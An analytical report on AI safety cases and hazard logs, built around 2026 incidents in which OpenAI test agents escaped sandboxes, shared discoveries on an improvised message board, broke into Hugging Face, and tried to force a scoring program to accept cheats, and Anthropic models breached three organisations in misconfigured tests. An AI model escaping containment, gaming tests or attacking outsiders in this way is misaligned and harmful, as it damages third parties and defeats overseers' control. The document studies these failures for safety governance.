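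Feakins and colleagues also question defining hazards by the size of a catastrophe. For example, they ask whether a model's badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when the damage could reach billions of dollars. In older industries, engineers record the hazard first and then assess how severe the harm could be. Under that approach, engineers would record an ordinary mistake by a coding assistant from the start, even if they expected it to cause at most a few hours of repairs.

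The DeepMind review offers some evidence that these methods help. Barrett's team used an established approach to safety cases and found two pathways to severe harm that didn't require a misaligned model. But no other team reviewed the same document without those methods, so it's unclear how much the methods contributed. Some of the success may have come from having six new people examine the document.

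Older industries also have a mixed record. The Nimrod's hazard log didn't prevent the fire. The established methods also assume engineers can describe a system and predict roughly what it will do. Feakins and colleagues accept that many quantitative techniques may not work well for AI models, and that multiplying probability by severity would give an infinite risk for any chance of human extinction. They suggest applying the ALARP test, but a developer would still need a way to judge what a precaution was worth.

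Another objection is that writing a safety case distorts people's thinking. Feakins and colleagues discuss the view of Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case involves collecting evidence throughout development. This answers Greenblatt only if the company records the evidence as it works, rather than assembling it in the last week before a release.

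The time a review takes may be the greater obstacle. One round of Barrett's review, covering one argument about one model, took four person-months, and developers now release models every few weeks. Developers could reuse much of a hazard log from one model to the next if someone checked which entries had changed. The reviewers also found many of the problems quickly in their first separate readings, so a short independent review could be worthwhile when there isn't time for a long one.

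The largest gap in these documents is the lack of analysis of mistakes as a failure pathway. DeepMind's researchers had already written about mistakes as a source of risk, and Anthropic mentioned honest mistakes in order to exclude them. Because both companies knew about the pathway, better methods for finding hazards would not by themselves have filled the gap. Neither company was obliged to analyse the pathway or show that its risk was low. ONR's rule that operators must justify what they screen out would address this more directly than another search for hazards.

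A hazard log would be a natural place to record the justifications, but Feakins and colleagues don't test this in their worked example. The example covers models that deceive their developers and models that help people make CBRN weapons, both hazards that AI developers were already studying.

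## Harm during AI training and testing as a test case

A model can harm outsiders before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their isolated environment and broke into another company's computers, and Anthropic then found that its own models had done something similar. Documents written before the attack are the best basis for judging whether developers had neglected this pathway, because they limit the effect of hindsight.

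### What people had written before July 2026

The idea wasn't new. In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues proposed that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop (which included training it) and to deploy. That year, Anthropic also suggested in its sketches of possible safety cases that a safety case should ideally limit the probability of catastrophe from "training or deploying" a system.

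OpenAI's rules concentrated on release. Under its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, OpenAI would not deploy a model that reached the High threshold until it had sufficiently reduced the risks. It required risk reduction during development, "irrespective of deployment plans", only for models that reached the Critical threshold. This distinction makes sense for misuse, because criminals can't use a model that nobody has released or stolen, but less so for a model that acts on its own, which could do harm wherever it runs.

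OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May, applied its risk assessments to models the company had released and, "in some cases", to internal models that might get around oversight. It described cyber risk largely as models helping malicious people. But it also listed loss of control as a risk, including a model evading its developer's controls, and its highest cyber tier described a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws without human help.

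| OpenAI's published rules | Misuse after release | Harm during training or testing |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All those in scope that OpenAI has released | Some internal models that might get around oversight |
| When OpenAI requires safeguards | From the High threshold | From the Critical threshold |
| Risk tiers | Established for cyberattacks and CBRN weapons | "Exploratory" for loss of control, except for self-improvement |
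| Probability | Estimated, but no figure published | Estimated for loss of control in general, but no figure published |

Independent researchers had come closer to addressing the pathway. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR concluded that the agents four AI companies used internally in February and March 2026 "plausibly had the means, motive, and opportunity" to start small rogue deployments, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. An agent is a model that can use tools and carry out a task in many steps. The agents couldn't yet have made such a deployment very hard to stop, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

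METR's study was a pilot, and any of the four companies could have withdrawn without the public knowing. METR assessed whether agents could keep running without permission, which is a slightly different question from whether they would attack an outside company during a test.

People had therefore found the pathway and begun to analyse it, though less thoroughly than misuse. OpenAI may have done more in private. It promises to document why it accepts each systemic risk and what could invalidate that reasoning, but outsiders can't see those documents. There is no published reason why this pathway received less analysis than misuse. This is evidence of neglect, but weaker evidence than if nothing had been published about the pathway at all.

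### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets. The attack began during ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran the test in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

The trouble had started two months earlier, during training. OpenAI gives these dates in its technical report:

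| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another on an internal service | Nothing recorded |
| 26 May | Reached the internet | Around this time, one team noticed the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Searched the internal network | Traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
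| 4–7 July | Overloaded the internal service | Took it offline, fixed known flaws and resumed cyber tests |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again and rebuilt their message board | Nothing recorded |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect the attack |
| 19–21 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | Detected the activity, linked it to Hugging Face and disclosed it |

Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI noticed anything wrong. The agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

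Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces much of it to tasks the agents couldn't solve. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among them. The agents rarely gave up. They looked for answers elsewhere and thought Hugging Face might have some.

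OpenAI asked outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on the six days that two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent working at the company. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a way of cheating on any ExploitGym task. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheat.

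The agents that broke into Hugging Face, an outside company, did so to get a better test result. OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores, because OpenAI's version of the program did not make the check that worried them. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical.

OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests so that it could measure the models' full capabilities. That is a good reason to remove the filters, but it doesn't explain the lack of monitoring, since a monitor that doesn't block anything wouldn't have lowered the models' scores. OpenAI already had software that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and used it on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these tests.

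OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. The system raised an alert at a point in the recording more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This result probably overstates how well the system would detect a new attack, since OpenAI had used its investigation of this one to improve it. A new incident in September was a fairer test. A model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, and the system flagged it within 15 minutes.

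The independent investigation is least useful for assessing neglect. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The decisions that best show what staff thought of the danger came in May and June, and the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of them.

### The breaches at Anthropic

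OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to start checking its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests that day, after finding signs that Claude had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, which it made public on 30 July. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 test runs.

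The earliest incident dated from April, so a breach had gone unnoticed for about three months. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. Each was attempting a hacking exercise in a misconfigured environment and treated the real systems it reached as part of the simulation. Anthropic says the models had their usual safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that it adds on release.

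On that account, the breaches by Anthropic's models were much closer to honest mistakes than to scheming. The models had misunderstood where they were, whereas OpenAI's agents sometimes recognised that they were attacking a real company and carried on. Anthropic's analysis of misalignment left out honest mistakes, so even a perfect version might have done nothing to prevent the three breaches by its models.

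The review also shows how repetition can make a rare event likely. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. If every run carried that risk independently, someone who watched 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing an incident, but the chance of at least one in all 141,000 would have been about 95%. In reality, one badly configured environment can affect many runs, so the incidents probably cluster, and checking the environment is more useful than counting runs.

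### What the developers changed

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards for its results) on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that the largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The attack was only one of the reasons, as OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

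The company extended its monitors to all RL training and testing in which a model can use tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, a default they did not have on 27 June.

OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, reports that Anthropic temporarily halted training, strengthened security and made organisational changes. The entry gives little detail, so it is hard to tell whether Anthropic also changed how it analyses this failure pathway.

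On 28 September, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents.

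This would move the safety argument to before the danger starts. But a lot depends on what counts as a training run. The agents developed some of their bad habits in training, but they attacked Hugging Face during a test. A safety case that stopped at the end of training could miss the same pathway again.

OpenAI's later account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, is broader and covers research, internal deployment and external deployment. The Chinese technology site IT之家 summarises the details in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI says the July attack showed that it can't rely on sandboxes alone. It no longer connects frontier training environments to the live internet, and a central control can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. It is also introducing a safety case process that requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. It halted training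 and testing of its most capable models for 11 days after the September incident.

Once employees start using a model, it may get access to the internet, internal messages and the company's code. OpenAI accepts that the risk rises at this stage, and relies more on the model's training and on live monitoring. So the isolation that protects outsiders during research weakens before public release, the stage that the older rules mainly covered.

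OpenAI has since suggested that other companies follow a similar rule. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, describes the proposal, made by OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. At the first level, they would have to show that people can still monitor the model. The proposal leaves open who would enforce this. InfoCom also reports that Anthropic has delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, which Anthropic says is unrelated to any security incident.

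### Unseen, underestimated or badly handled

Three explanations of the July attack are possible, and they call for different remedies. OpenAI might not have seen the pathway, might have seen it but dismissed it as too unlikely, or might have analysed it well but failed to act on the analysis.

People had clearly foreseen escape from a sandbox, since a sandbox exists to prevent it. They seem to have missed a step within the pathway, in which agents from separate tests pooled their discoveries. Hugging Face's chief executive called the attack "very weird and unprecedented", and an investigator writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence called it "absolutely wild".

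That step can change the risk enormously. Suppose an escape requires three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making any one of them. An agent working alone has a one in a billion chance of making all three, so the chance that any of 1,200 isolated agents escapes is about 1 in 830,000. If the agents share what they find, only one of them has to make each discovery:

(1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰)³ ≈ 0.34

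In this invented example, the chance rises from less than one in 800,000 to about one in three, even though the agents and the flaws are the same. Analysts who assumed that the sandboxes kept agents apart would have calculated the lower figure. The engineers at the chemical works made a similar mistake when they treated the gauge and the alarm as independent.

If the problem was an unseen step, developers need to search more widely for pathways and involve people who don't share their assumptions. OpenAI moved in this direction in November, when it agreed to let four organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's hope that the organisations will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated". But each has a set topic. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale,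 told reporters that the scopes were very narrow, that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her view that employees are the people who reveal an assessor's blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

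The main evidence that OpenAI underestimated the danger is that it monitored much of its training and coding, but not tests in which it had removed other safeguards and told a capable model to hack. That choice is easier to understand if the company trusted the sandbox and thought an escape very unlikely. The technical report says that the controls balanced security and usefulness according to OpenAI's "understanding of the threat at the time". OpenAI's confidence in the sandbox remains an inference, because no published probability confirms it.

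The remedy in this case is to stop letting a low, untested estimate decide how much protection a pathway gets. ONR's exception for high hazards and uncertain risks would have required OpenAI to start from what the model could do if it got out. A duty to justify would also have helped, because someone would have had to write down why the monitors didn't cover ExploitGym. That might have taken an hour, and OpenAI could have discovered that there was no good reason without studying the pathway for as long as it had studied biological weapons.

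A good deal of evidence also suggests that people handled the warnings badly. A team saw forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, responders knew that agents were using an improvised message board but still advised that the test could continue. Even after the July outage, the leaders of the response did not understand the board's significance. OpenAI admits that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the attack, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others.

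The remedy for bad handling is clearer authority to stop a run and faster escalation, which OpenAI has begun to introduce. At Anthropic, where someone misconfigured the tests, the remedy would be to check each environment before running a model in it. More analysis of the pathway would add little if people already knew what to do and didn't do it.

But the responders' advice on 27 June seems to reflect an inadequate analysis rather than a failure to follow an adequate one. If anyone had traced the pathway from shared notes to pooled discoveries to an attack on an outsider, the responders could have recognised its first steps. Instead, they treated the alert as a security problem inside one test. The missing monitors were also a gap in the plan itself, since nobody had intended them to run there.

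Underestimation therefore seems the best single explanation for what happened at OpenAI. A missed step apparently made the estimate too low, and poor escalation kept anyone from correcting it. Anthropic's breaches look more like bad handling, although the lack of monitoring suggests that the company also trusted its test environments too much. Better security can solve only part of the problem at either company. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

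California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes a harsher view. He sued OpenAI on 16 November and called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports an allegation by Bonta's office that company officials admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If many of those cases came before July, it would be much harder to argue that OpenAI could reasonably have thought an escape unlikely. Published accounts of the suit don't give dates for the cases, and Bonta accuses OpenAI in the suit of withholding details of the full set.

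OpenAI responds in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI developer has identified. This may be a fair complaint about unequal treatment, but it also makes it harder to claim that nobody foresaw the pathway.

METR wants independent researchers to lead or review in-depth investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR has already documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. To determine which explanation is right, investigators would also need the companies' risk assessments and internal messages from before July. The California suit might make some of OpenAI's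 public.
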